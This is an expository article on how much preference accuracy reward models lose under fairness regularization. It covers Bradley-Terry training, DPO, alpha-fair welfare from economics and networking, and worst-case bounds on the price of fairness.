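# How much preference accuracy does fairness regularization of reward models cost?

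## Reward models, preference accuracy and what fairness can mean for them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much people would like that answer. Developers train reward models on human comparisons of answers, then use the scores to improve a language model, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model learns to write answers that score well. The scores can have unintended biases, such as favouring long answers over short ones, one dialect of English over another, or the preferences of most annotators over those of the rest.

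Fairness regularization is one remedy. The developer adds a term to the training objective that penalizes uneven rewards or unequal treatment of groups. Because training then optimizes for fairness as well as accuracy, the model may predict human choices less accurately. The size of this drop in accuracy depends on how researchers measure it and what they are trying to equalize, and published work differs on both.

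### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt with two answers, one of which a human preferred. Nobody tells the model what score an answer deserves. The usual way around this, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, is to assume that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. The formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

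P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The margin m of a pair is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. Training adjusts the network to make the average of the following loss as small as possible over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(m)

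Suppose a user asks why there are two tides a day, and the model scores the annotator's preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The margin m is 0.8, the model's probability for the human choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the margin would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(m), which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Training therefore changes margins most on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, but it also keeps widening margins that are already positive.

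The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both scores for the tides question changes neither the margin nor the loss. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions imply the same human choices if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Comparisons between answers to one prompt therefore don't determine the general level of the scores for that prompt, which matters a good deal when trying to even out scores across prompts.

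### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is selection. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to filter training data. The more ambitious use is to train the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

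where π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy. The number β sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy can drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can reach the same objective without training a separate reward model. The policy that maximizes it has a known form: it multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

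r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Because Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels from every margin. The policy's own probabilities can then go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, and this is the method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The term β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] is the implicit reward. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit margin is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14.

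Any penalty written in terms of margins therefore applies to DPO as well as to an ordinary reward model, but the results may differ. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared explicit and implicit reward models with the same starting model, data and loss. The implicit models relied more on the particular words of an answer, and they ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than the explicit ones did. On mathematics and code, which neither type had trained on, the implicit models did as well or better.

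### Accuracy, fit and the quality of the trained model

Preference accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of held-out preference pairs with a positive margin. Guessing gives 50%. Some benchmarks are harder. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model must find the one correct answer among four, so guessing gives 25% and the scores are not comparable with accuracy on pairs.

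Accuracy does not depend on the size of a margin. If a fairness penalty changes the margins of two held-out pairs from 3.0 and 0.5 to 0.5 each, the model still ranks both pairs as the humans did. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so a paper that reports only accuracy would show no loss. But the model's probability for the first human choice falls from 0.95 to 0.62, and the average log-likelihood of the two choices, which is the preference fit, drops from −0.26 to −0.47.

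A smaller margin can fit people's preferences better. If 73 people in 100 prefer the first answer, the margin that best fits their choices is about 1. A margin of 3 overstates the agreement and lowers the average log-likelihood from −0.58 to −0.86, while accuracy stays at 73%. Evening out margins can thus improve the fit of an overconfident model and worsen that of a well-calibrated one. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes accuracy from fit, arguing that a reward model should be both "ordinal", meaning that it ranks answers correctly, and "cardinal", meaning that it captures how strong a preference is. One part of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues also tests margins, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks that the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among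 the right ones.

Developers ultimately care about the quality of the final language model, which a reward model's accuracy predicts imperfectly. The link is strong for best-of-N sampling, where Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models between the benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers. Accuracy was less informative for reinforcement learning. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, the benchmark separated the poor reward models from the rest, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy descended from different base models.

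Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had already found only a weak positive relation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, partly explained this by proving that reinforcement learning slows down when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, however well it ranks them. In their test, a policy of 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were tightly bunched than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Accuracy still matters, because with a less accurate reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may later fall. For best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

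Later work also found that more accurate reward models don't reliably train better policies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Even the accuracy measures they had refined for the purpose correlated below 0.4 with the gain in reward, and in some settings negatively. One reason is that a wrongly low score for a mediocre answer can stop the policy from settling on it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that compare two stories and write a verdict instead of giving a score. Judges that reasoned before the verdict were more accurate at every size, yet judges that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the reasoning itself may not explain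 the worse policies.

A weakness of these last experiments is that they used another reward model, not people, to judge the finished policy. They still show that there is no simple conversion from lost preference accuracy to lost policy quality. Losing a point of accuracy to a fairness penalty may make the final model no worse under reinforcement learning but noticeably worse under best-of-N sampling. A penalty that leaves accuracy intact could still slow training if it bunches the scores of likely answers together.

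### What there is to even out

Fairness refers to at least three different aims in this literature: similar rewards for different kinds of data, equal treatment of demographic groups, and due weight for the preferences of annotators who disagree.

In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) aim for similar rewards across kinds of data. They trained an ordinary reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Preferred answers averaged −1.39 and rejected ones −2.26 on the helpfulness data, compared with −4.15 and −5.23 on the harmlessness data. Preferred answers score higher on average within each kind, but the average rejected helpfulness answer outscores the average preferred harmlessness answer by almost two points. Ouyang and colleagues argue that a policy trained on such scores becomes more helpful but neglects harmlessness,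 and they add a penalty on uneven margins to counter this. They say that their "fairness" concerns the allocation of rewards and differs from social bias.

That gap is consistent with the human judgements, because no annotator compared answers across the two kinds of prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any part of the gap that depends only on the prompt also leaves the best policy under the KL objective unchanged. The gap matters when a developer ranks answers to different prompts on one scale, for instance to pick the best samples for further training. Ouyang and colleagues treat length bias as another case of the same problem, but two answers to one prompt often differ in length, so evening out the scores of long and short answers directly changes the margin between them and can reverse their ranking.

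Some researchers test whether reward models treat demographic groups differently. *The Dialect Tax (2026)* used texts paired across standard American English and African American English. A model that scored only the meaning would show no average gap between the two versions, but eight of the ten reward models showed a statistically significant one. Every model favoured one dialect on some tasks and the other on the rest, so a flat bonus for African American English would correct some gaps and widen others. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All (2025)* found significant differences between demographic groups in every reward model it tested, though the best-performing models tended to have smaller gaps. This is encouraging, but it compares finished models that differ in many respects, so it does not show what happens to one model's accuracy when a developer forces its gaps to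 close. Choi and colleagues ran that experiment with their method, Faro.

Another problem arises when annotators disagree with one another. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) give each annotator a separate reward function and then ask how to combine these into one. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one. A single reward model fitted to all of them gives the blunt answer a margin of about 0.85. It agrees only with the majority, so its accuracy is 70%, the highest that any single ranking of the two answers can reach. A developer can average the annotators' rewards, give priority to the least satisfied annotators, or train separate models for separate groups, and each choice changes what "accurate" means.

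A finding about one of these aims does not carry over to the others. A developer could equalize the average scores of helpfulness and harmlessness data without reducing a dialect gap within each. Equal average scores for two dialects would not help the 30 annotators who wanted tact, who may belong to every demographic group. The aims also affect accuracy differently, since shifting the level of scores between prompts can leave it unchanged, but siding with a minority of annotators on a pair must lower agreement with the pooled data.

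### One letter, several meanings

These papers use the same symbols for different things, and alpha is the most confusing case. From here on, α stands only for the inequality aversion of alpha-fair welfare, a family of rules from economics for weighing one party's gain against another's. At α = 0 the rule adds up everyone's utility, and a larger α gives more weight to whoever is worst off. Park and colleagues also use alpha for a parameter of this sort, but theirs runs in the opposite direction, from the plain average at 0 to priority for the worst-off annotator as the value goes to minus infinity. Ouyang and colleagues instead use alpha for the weight of the penalty.

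| Work | Symbol in the paper | Meaning in the paper | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | α | weight of the fairness term | λ, the penalty weight |
| Ouyang and colleagues | τ | choice of fairness measure within a family that Lan and colleagues defined in 2010 | τ |
| Choi and colleagues | τ | largest gap between groups that the constraint allows | tolerance |
| Choi and colleagues | λ | penalty weights that training adjusts as it goes | learned penalty weights |
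| Park and colleagues | α | rule for combining annotators' rewards | described in words |
| Razin and colleagues, on reward variance | λ | price of moving away from the original model | β |

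## What each value of alpha says about fairness

Alpha-fair welfare turns the utilities of several parties into a single number, so that a decision-maker can compare outcomes that suit different people. Utility can be any measure of benefit, such as an income, the speed of an internet connection or an annotator's satisfaction with an answer. If party i has utility u_i, welfare is

W_α(u) = Σ u_i^(1−α) / (1−α), for α ≥ 0 other than 1

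W_α(u) = Σ log u_i, for α = 1

The logarithm replaces the first formula at α = 1, where that formula would divide by zero. It fits there because (u^(1−α) − 1) / (1−α) approaches log u as α approaches 1, and subtracting a constant from every term doesn't change which outcome has the highest W. The decision-maker looks for the combination of utilities with the highest W in the utility set, which contains every combination that the parties can have at the same time.

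At every finite α, welfare rises when one party gains and nobody loses, so the rule never favors levelling down, which makes some parties worse off and benefits no one. Rules that reward only equality can favor it. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) adds that a measure of equality gives no priority to the disadvantaged, and can score a more even spread of wealth among millionaires as highly as help for the very poor.

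### From incomes to internet traffic

The formula comes from the study of income inequality. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed it in 1970, in a paper that, according to Aaberge (2017), radically changed how economists think about measuring inequality. Serge-Christophe Kolm had reached similar ideas independently. Atkinson built on work from the 1960s by John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow on people's aversion to risk (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012, *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*). A society with α above 0 accepts a lower total income in return for less inequality, just as a cautious person accepts a lower expected income in return for less risk.

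Atkinson started from the principle, which Sattinger (2019) attributes to Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, that moving a small amount of income from a richer person to a poorer one should raise total welfare. The formula satisfies this principle for every α above 0, but α determines how much the transfer is worth. Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 40, an average of 25. At α = 1, the formula rates this outcome the same as both people having 20, so losing 20% of total income would be acceptable if the rest were shared equally. At α = 2, it rates the outcome the same as both having 16, so the acceptable loss rises to 36%. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, regards this as a major feature of the measure because it makes value judgements about distribution explicit.

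Thirty years later the same family appeared in computer networking. TCP, the protocol that controls how fast most computers send data, tended to give less speed to connections that crossed many congested links. In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) looked for protocols that share capacity fairly without help from routers. They first needed a definition of fairness, and the existing ones conflicted. Proportional fairness, which Frank Kelly had recently proposed, gave less to connections that used more of the network. Max-min fairness gave absolute priority to the slowest connection. Mo and Walrand's definition has a parameter that gives proportional fairness at 1 and approaches max-min fairness as the parameter grows.

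Unlike reward scores, incomes and connection speeds have a meaningful zero (no money or no data) and are measured in the same units for everyone.

### Alpha as an exchange rate

When a party's utility rises by a small amount, welfare rises by u^(−α) times that amount. An extra unit therefore counts for more when it goes to a party with less. Dividing the value of a unit to a poorer party i by its value to a richer party j gives

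exchange rate = (u_j / u_i)^α

Chen and Hooker explain that this rate is the most units party j can lose for each unit party i gains without lowering welfare. It holds only for small transfers, because a large one changes the ratio between the two utilities.

The economist Arthur Okun compared such transfers to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. If party j is twice as well off, the rule at α = 1 allows a transfer that loses up to half its value on the way. The allowed loss rises to three quarters at α = 2 and 97% at α = 5.

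A small network of the kind that Mo and Walrand discuss shows how alpha affects an allocation. The network has two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. Each link carries one short connection, and a long connection uses both links. Every unit of speed given to the long connection takes one unit from each short connection, or two in total.

| α | Most that a party twice as well off gives up for one unit to the poorer party | Speed of the long connection | Speed of each short connection | Total speed |
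|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| α → ∞ | no limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

At α = 1, the rule takes two units of speed from the short connections for each unit it gives the long one, until the short connections are exactly twice as fast. At α = 2, it continues until they are only 1.41 times as fast. Raising α from 0 to 1 gives the long connection a third of a link's capacity, and raising it from 1 to infinity adds only another sixth.

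### The arguments for particular values

At α = 0 the formula adds up utilities, as classical utilitarianism does. The economist John Harsanyi defended this in 1955 with a theorem about choice under uncertainty. If individuals and society both choose consistently between gambles, as expected utility theory requires, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights are equal if everyone's utility is on a common scale and everyone counts alike. Harsanyi also argued, more intuitively, that people who had an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility.

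Bertsimas and colleagues also offer a practical reason. If winners can compensate losers with money, it makes sense to maximize the total and divide it afterwards. Annotators who disagree about a chatbot's tone can't compensate each other this way, and maximizing the total does not account for who gets what. In the table, for example, the long connection gets nothing. Chen and Hooker give the example of a power cut after a natural disaster. Repairing urban lines first restores electricity to the most households quickly but can leave rural areas without power for a very long time.

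At α = 1, the rule selects the proportionally fair allocation, meaning that no feasible change makes the parties' percentage changes add up to more than zero. In the network, moving 0.1 units of speed away from the long connection at this allocation slows it by 30% and speeds up each short connection by 15%, so the changes add up to zero. From equal speeds of 0.5, the same move slows the long connection by 20% and speeds up each short one by 20%. The sum is positive, so the equal allocation is not proportionally fair. Engineers use proportional fairness to allocate bandwidth and to time traffic signals, and *Fairness and stability of end to end congestion control* describes two broad classes of algorithms that converge to it.

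John Nash had arrived at the same rule in 1950 by a different route, asking what two rational bargainers should agree on. Nash required that the agreement leave no joint gain unused, that it treat bargainers in identical positions identically, and that removing options they would not have chosen make no difference. The result also had to be independent of the zero and the units in which each bargainer's utility happens to be expressed. Only one solution meets all four conditions, which is to maximize the product of the parties' gains over what each would have if the talks failed:

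(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2)

Here d_1 and d_2 are the fallback utilities. When both are zero, this is alpha-fairness at α = 1, because maximizing the product of the utilities is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Later theorists showed that some realistic procedures of offer and counter-offer lead to the same result.

Chen and Hooker doubt that this makes the result fair. Even rational bargainers can reach an unfair result if they start from an unfair position. If two parties divide ten units and both have a fallback of zero, the Nash solution gives them five each. If the first party's fallback is four, they get seven and three. The same could happen with annotators if the fallback is the language model before training, since a group the old model already served well would keep its lead. Chen and Hooker also object to the condition on units, because it makes the solution the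 same whether a party cares a great deal or hardly at all. Judging fairness arguably requires comparing how much the parties care.

In networks, setting α = 2 minimizes total transfer time, because welfare becomes −Σ 1/u and 1/u is the time a connection with speed u needs to send one unit of data. For the three connections in the table, that total is 5.83 at α = 2, compared with 6 under both proportional and max-min fairness. This is a good argument for α = 2 when the parties are downloading files of equal size, but it does not apply to annotators, because the reciprocal of someone's satisfaction does not measure anything in particular.

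As α grows without limit, the worst-off party gets absolute priority. In a network, this gives the max-min allocation, where no connection can speed up without slowing another that is equally fast or slower. The philosophical argument for this priority comes from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. In Chen and Hooker's summary, a rational person would accept being the worst off under a policy only if the worst-off person would have fared even worse under every other policy. The best policy is therefore the one whose worst-off member does best. Repeating the argument for the second worst off, and so on upwards, gives a stricter version called leximax (other writers call it leximin).

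Harsanyi and Rawls used much the same thought experiment but reached opposite ends of the scale. They disagreed about whether someone behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anybody. Under that assumption, a large gain in other positions can justify a small risk of ending up in a bad one. Rawls rejected the assumption because the person chooses only once, with everything at stake, and has no evidence for the probabilities.

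Even if Rawls was right, his argument may not apply to reward models. It concerned the basic institutions of a society and how they distribute "primary goods", which are things any rational person would want, such as liberties, opportunities and income. A reward score measures how much someone likes an answer. Under max-min fairness, an annotator who dislikes nearly everything becomes the worst-off party and decides the outcome. Chen and Hooker think the principle can plausibly extend to distributive justice in general, especially when combined with some concern for efficiency, which limits how much is sacrificed to help the disadvantaged.

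Bertsimas and colleagues also connect the limit with a second bargaining solution, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have had. This coincides with max-min fairness when all parties have the same maximum, but not in general. Suppose that one party could get at most 10 and another at most 4, with a straight-line trade-off between those extremes. Max-min fairness equalizes their satisfaction at about 2.9 each, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each party half of its maximum, or 5 and 2.

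None of these arguments gives a reason to choose a specific value, such as 3 or 0.7. Chen and Hooker object that α has no apparent meaning outside the formula, which makes it hard to choose a value for a given application. They prefer a parameter in the same units as utility, which sets how close a party's utility must be to the lowest for that party to get priority. A hospital manager, for example, could express this distance in years of life.

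### Why reward scores do not fit the formula

Alpha-fairness requires non-negative utilities, and the rate at which it trades one utility for another depends on their ratio. Ratios of Bradley-Terry scores aren't meaningful, because human comparisons determine only the differences between scores and not where zero lies.

Negative scores are common. On the HH-RLHF data described earlier, even the preferred answers averaged below zero. The logarithm at α = 1 is undefined for negative scores. At α = 2, negative scores count as better than positive ones, so a score of −1 adds 1 to welfare and a score of +1 subtracts 1. Only the plain sum at α = 0 still works.

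Adding a large constant to make all the scores positive does not solve the problem, because the choice of constant affects the result. Suppose two annotators score answer X at 1 and 9, and answer Y at 3 and 4. At α = 1, the products are 9 for X and 12 for Y, so Y wins. After adding 5 to every score, the products are 84 and 72, so X wins, even though both sets of scores predict the same human choices.

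A developer could instead take each group's preference accuracy as its utility. Accuracy is never negative, but where to set its zero is debatable, since guessing already gives 50%. If a model is 80% accurate for one group and 60% for another, the exchange rate at α = 2 is about 1.8. If utility is measured in points above chance, the same accuracies become 30 and 10, and the exchange rate is 9. Margins have a more meaningful zero, the point at which the model rates two answers equally, but they are negative whenever the model ranks a pair wrongly.

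### An exponential rule for rewards

Park and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty with a formula that accepts negative rewards. If r_i is annotator i's reward for an answer, N is the number of annotators and k stands for the rule's parameter, the combined reward is

A_k(r) = (1/k) log [(1/N) Σ exp(k r_i)], for k ≠ 0

and the plain average of the rewards at k = 0. The parameter runs in the opposite direction from α. As k goes to minus infinity, the combined reward approaches the lowest of the annotators' rewards. As k goes to plus infinity it approaches the highest, so positive values favour the annotators who are already most satisfied. Only negative values express aversion to inequality.

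The two families follow from nearly the same axioms. Both treat all parties alike, respond to any party's gain, change smoothly, and ignore parties whose rewards are the same under both options. If the ranking must also stay the same when all rewards are multiplied by a positive number, the result is the power formula of alpha-fairness. If it must instead stay the same when a constant is added to all rewards, the result is the exponential formula. Under the exponential formula, the exchange rate between a better-off annotator j and a worse-off annotator i is exp(−k(r_j − r_i)), which depends on the gap between their rewards, not the ratio. At k = −1, an annotator who is one point better off gives up at most 2.7 points for the other to gain one, regardless of where the reward scale has its zero.

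The constant must be the same for every annotator, however. Park and colleagues' appendix states the property for a separate constant for each annotator, but apart from the plain average the rule does not have it in that form. The two answers from the earlier example show the difference:

| Scores from the two annotators | Answer X | Answer Y | Higher average | Higher product (α = 1) | Higher under the exponential rule (k = −1) |
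|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 9 | 3 and 4 | X | Y | Y |
| 5 added to every score | 6 and 14 | 8 and 9 | X | X | Y |
| 4 added to the first annotator's scores only | 5 and 9 | 7 and 4 | X | X | X |

In all three rows, the first annotator prefers Y by two points and the second prefers X by five. Because each annotator only compares one answer with another, the data determine the differences between each person's scores but not their overall level. The data therefore cannot show whether the first annotator is worse off than the second. Any rule that gives priority to the worst off needs outside information or a convention about levels, and only the plain average works without it.

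Park and colleagues make such an assumption for one of their theorems, which holds if all annotators' rewards share a lower bound. They also cite Zhong and colleagues (2024), who subtract each party's lowest reward before multiplying. This gives everyone a zero point, but it treats everyone's least favourite answer as equally bad.

The choice of scale also changes what a given parameter value means. If we take exp(r) as the utility instead of r, the exponential rule becomes alpha-fairness with α = 1 − k, so k = −1 corresponds to α = 2. Averaging the reward scores then becomes Nash's rule (proportional fairness) instead of the utilitarian rule. A developer who averages annotators' rewards could therefore call the result utilitarian or proportionally fair, depending on whether r or exp(r) counts as utility.

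Under the exponential rule, adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't change the ranking, but multiplying them can, since doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling k. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale in one sense, because a margin of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer. But that scale measures how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much they care. An annotator who picks the same answer 95% of the time has a margin of 2.9, and one who picks it 73% of the time has a margin of 1, but the second may care just as much and choose less carefully.

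Annotators can also manipulate rules that favour the worst off. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators state how strongly they favour each of two answers as probabilities. The rule takes the lowest probability given to each answer and rescales the two numbers to add up to one. If one annotator honestly reports 60% for the first answer and everyone else reports 20%, the combined result is 33%. By claiming 87% instead, the lone annotator can raise the result to the 60% they wanted, no matter how many others there are. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for their influence on the outcome, and prove that this makes honesty the best strategy.

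The choice of rule does not seem to make learning harder. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) analyses RLHF with several parties, each with its own reward function, and compares three rules, which maximize the product of the parties' utilities, their average utility, or the utility of the worst-off party. The statistical error shrinks at the same rate for all three as the data grows. In that theoretical setting, the choice mainly determines what the policy optimizes, and so how much total utility is lost for fairness.

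## Theorems on the largest possible price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of total utility that a decision-maker gives up by choosing a fair allocation instead of the one with the highest total. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), defined it as

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair allocation) / highest possible total

A price of 0 means that fairness doesn't reduce total utility, and a price near 1 means that fairness removes almost all of it. In the network with two links and three connections described earlier, the highest total speed is 2. Proportional fairness lowers it to 1.67 and max-min fairness to 1.5, so their prices are 17% and 25%.

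Those figures are for one network. Bertsimas and colleagues wanted to find the largest possible price of fairness in any problem with a given number of parties, so that a decision-maker could bound the loss in advance without knowing the problem's details.

Some authors use "price of fairness" for a different quantity. *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation* (2026) divides the highest total by the highest total that a fair allocation can reach, and takes the largest such ratio over all problems. A loss of 75% is a price of 4 on that scale.

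### What the theorems assume

All utilities must be zero or more, which rules out raw reward scores. The utility set must also be compact and convex. Compactness means the set is bounded and includes its boundary, so a best allocation exists. Convexity means that if the parties can have either of two combinations of utilities, they can also have any mixture of the two. For example, if they can have 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, they can also have 5 and 5.

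Bertsimas and colleagues give two common reasons why a utility set is convex. The resources may be divisible, with each extra unit adding less utility than the one before. Or the decision-maker may be able to choose at random. For example, a coin flip between "all to you" and "all to me" gives each party half on average.

The simplest bounds also require equal maximum utilities, meaning that each party would get the same utility if the decision-maker cared about that party alone. Bertsimas and colleagues consider this a mild condition, because analysts often rescale utilities so that everyone's maximum is 1. Cao, Ding and Granot, in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), accept rescaling for utilities that only express each party's preferences, but reject it for utilities measured in real units, such as years of life gained from a kidney transplant. If one patient could gain 20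 years and another 5, rescaling would count each of the second patient's years four times as much as each of the first's.

### The bounds for proportional and max-min fairness

Under these conditions, with n parties,

price of proportional fairness ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

price of max-min fairness ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

| Number of parties | Highest price of proportional fairness | Highest price of max-min fairness |
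|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 64% |
| 16 | 56.3% | 77.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |

These bounds depend only on the number of parties. With two parties, even the strictest rule reduces the total by at most a ninth. With 100 parties, proportional fairness is guaranteed to preserve only 19% of the highest possible total, and max-min fairness only 4%.

The max-min bound is tight for every n, meaning that some problem reaches it. For three parties, the two-link network does, with a price of 25%. The proportional bound is tight when √n is a whole number. For other values of n, Cao and colleagues found the exact maximum, which is slightly lower than the bound. The gap peaks when n is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, such as 2, 6 or 12.

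For two parties, the true maximum is 6.7%, not 8.6%. It occurs, for example, when each party's utility can be at most 1 and the two utilities must satisfy 0.73u_1 + u_2 ≤ 1. The highest total utility is then 1.27, with 1 for the first party and 0.27 for the second. Proportional fairness gives them 0.68 and 0.50, a total of 1.18.

### Why the proportional bound holds

The proof compares the fair allocation with the best one in a larger, simpler set. For example, a network might have two links of capacity 1, each carrying its own short connection, and two long connections that use both links. Proportional fairness gives each short connection a speed of 0.5 and each long one 0.25.

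Let p_j be party j's utility under proportional fairness, with everyone's maximum scaled to 1. By definition, no feasible change makes the percentage changes add up to more than zero. Rearranging that condition gives an inequality that every feasible allocation u satisfies:

w_1u_1 + … + w_nu_n ≤ 1, where w_j = 1/(n p_j)

The allocations for which the left side equals 1 form a supporting hyperplane, a flat surface that touches the utility set at the fair allocation and has the whole set on one side. This step requires convexity, because a set with a dent may have no such surface at that point. In the example, the weight w_j is 0.5 for a short connection and 1 for a long one.

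Suppose the decision-maker could choose any utilities between 0 and 1 that satisfy the inequality. This larger set contains every feasible allocation, so its highest total is at least as high as the true one. Finding that total is a knapsack problem. Each party is an item with value 1 and weight w_j, the knapsack holds a weight of 1, and the packer may split items. Packing the lightest items first gives the highest total. In the example, the two short connections fill the knapsack, for a total of 2.

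It remains to check how low the fair total can be if y items fit. The fair total is the sum of the p_j, and p_j = 1/(n w_j). The packed items weigh 1 altogether, and their part of the fair total is smallest when they all weigh the same, 1/y. Each then contributes y/n, or y²/n for all of them. Each item left out contributes at least 1/n, because no weight can exceed 1. (Any party could have a utility of 1 with everyone else at 0, and putting that allocation into the inequality gives w_j ≤ 1.) Therefore

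fair total / highest total ≥ [y²/n + (n − y)/n] / y = y/n + 1/y − 1/n

The right side is smallest at y = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n, and subtracting this from 1 gives the bound. In the example, n = 4 and y = √n = 2, and the price is exactly 25%. When √n is not a whole number, the knapsack would have to contain a fraction of an item, and the proof slightly overestimates the price because of that item. Cao and colleagues remove this overestimate by solving the optimization problem exactly instead of relaxing it.

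The max-min proof uses the same method, starting from the highest utility φ that all parties can have at once. The fair total is at least nφ, and by the knapsack argument, the highest total is at most n + 1 − 1/φ. The ratio of the first bound to the second is lowest at φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

### A bound for every alpha

In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues extended the result to every α above 0, under the same conditions:

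price of fairness ≤ 1 − min over x in [1, n] of (x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x)

The formula looks arbitrary, but the fraction is easy to derive from a network. Suppose that there are x links, each carrying one short connection, and that n − x long connections each use all the links. The highest total speed is x, with every short connection at full speed and the long ones at zero. Giving a long connection one more unit of speed takes a unit from every short connection, or x units in all. An α-fair rule accepts this until the exchange rate, (short speed / long speed)^α, has fallen to x. The short connections therefore end up x^(1/α) times as fast as the long ones. Since the speeds on each link add up to 1,

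long speed = 1 / (x^(1/α) + n − x)

total speed = (x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1/α) + n − x)

Dividing this total by the highest possible total, x, gives the fraction in the bound. If x could be any number between 1 and n, the bound would equal the price of fairness in the worst network of this kind, but a real network needs a whole number of links. Bertsimas and colleagues also varied how much of a shared resource each party uses, which let them construct problems whose price of fairness is within half a percentage point of the bound on average, and within 2.3 points in the least favourable case they tried.

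At α = 1, the denominator becomes x² + nx − x² = nx, and the fraction reduces to x/n + 1/x − 1/n. This is the expression from the knapsack proof with x in place of y, so the new bound agrees with the old one. As α goes to infinity, x^(1/α) approaches 1 and the fraction approaches n / [x(n + 1 − x)]. The minimum of this expression is again 4n/(n + 1)², at x = (n + 1)/2.

With 100 parties, the bound is 64% at α = 0.5, 81% at α = 1 and 90% at α = 2. For large n, the guaranteed share of the highest total shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). If the number of parties grows a hundredfold, that share falls to about a fifth of what it was at α = 0.5, a tenth at α = 1 and a hundredth under max-min fairness. A larger α therefore raises the worst-case loss mainly when there are many parties. With two parties, the bound rises only from 6.8% at α = 0.5 to 11.1% in the max-min limit.

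### What makes fairness expensive

Fairness greatly reduces the total benefit when many parties need far more of a shared resource than the others for the same benefit. With 100 parties, the worst network for proportional fairness has 10 links, 10 short connections and 90 long ones. Serving only the short connections gives a total speed of 10. Proportional fairness slows each short connection from 1 to 0.1 and gives each long one only 0.01, so the total falls to 1.9.

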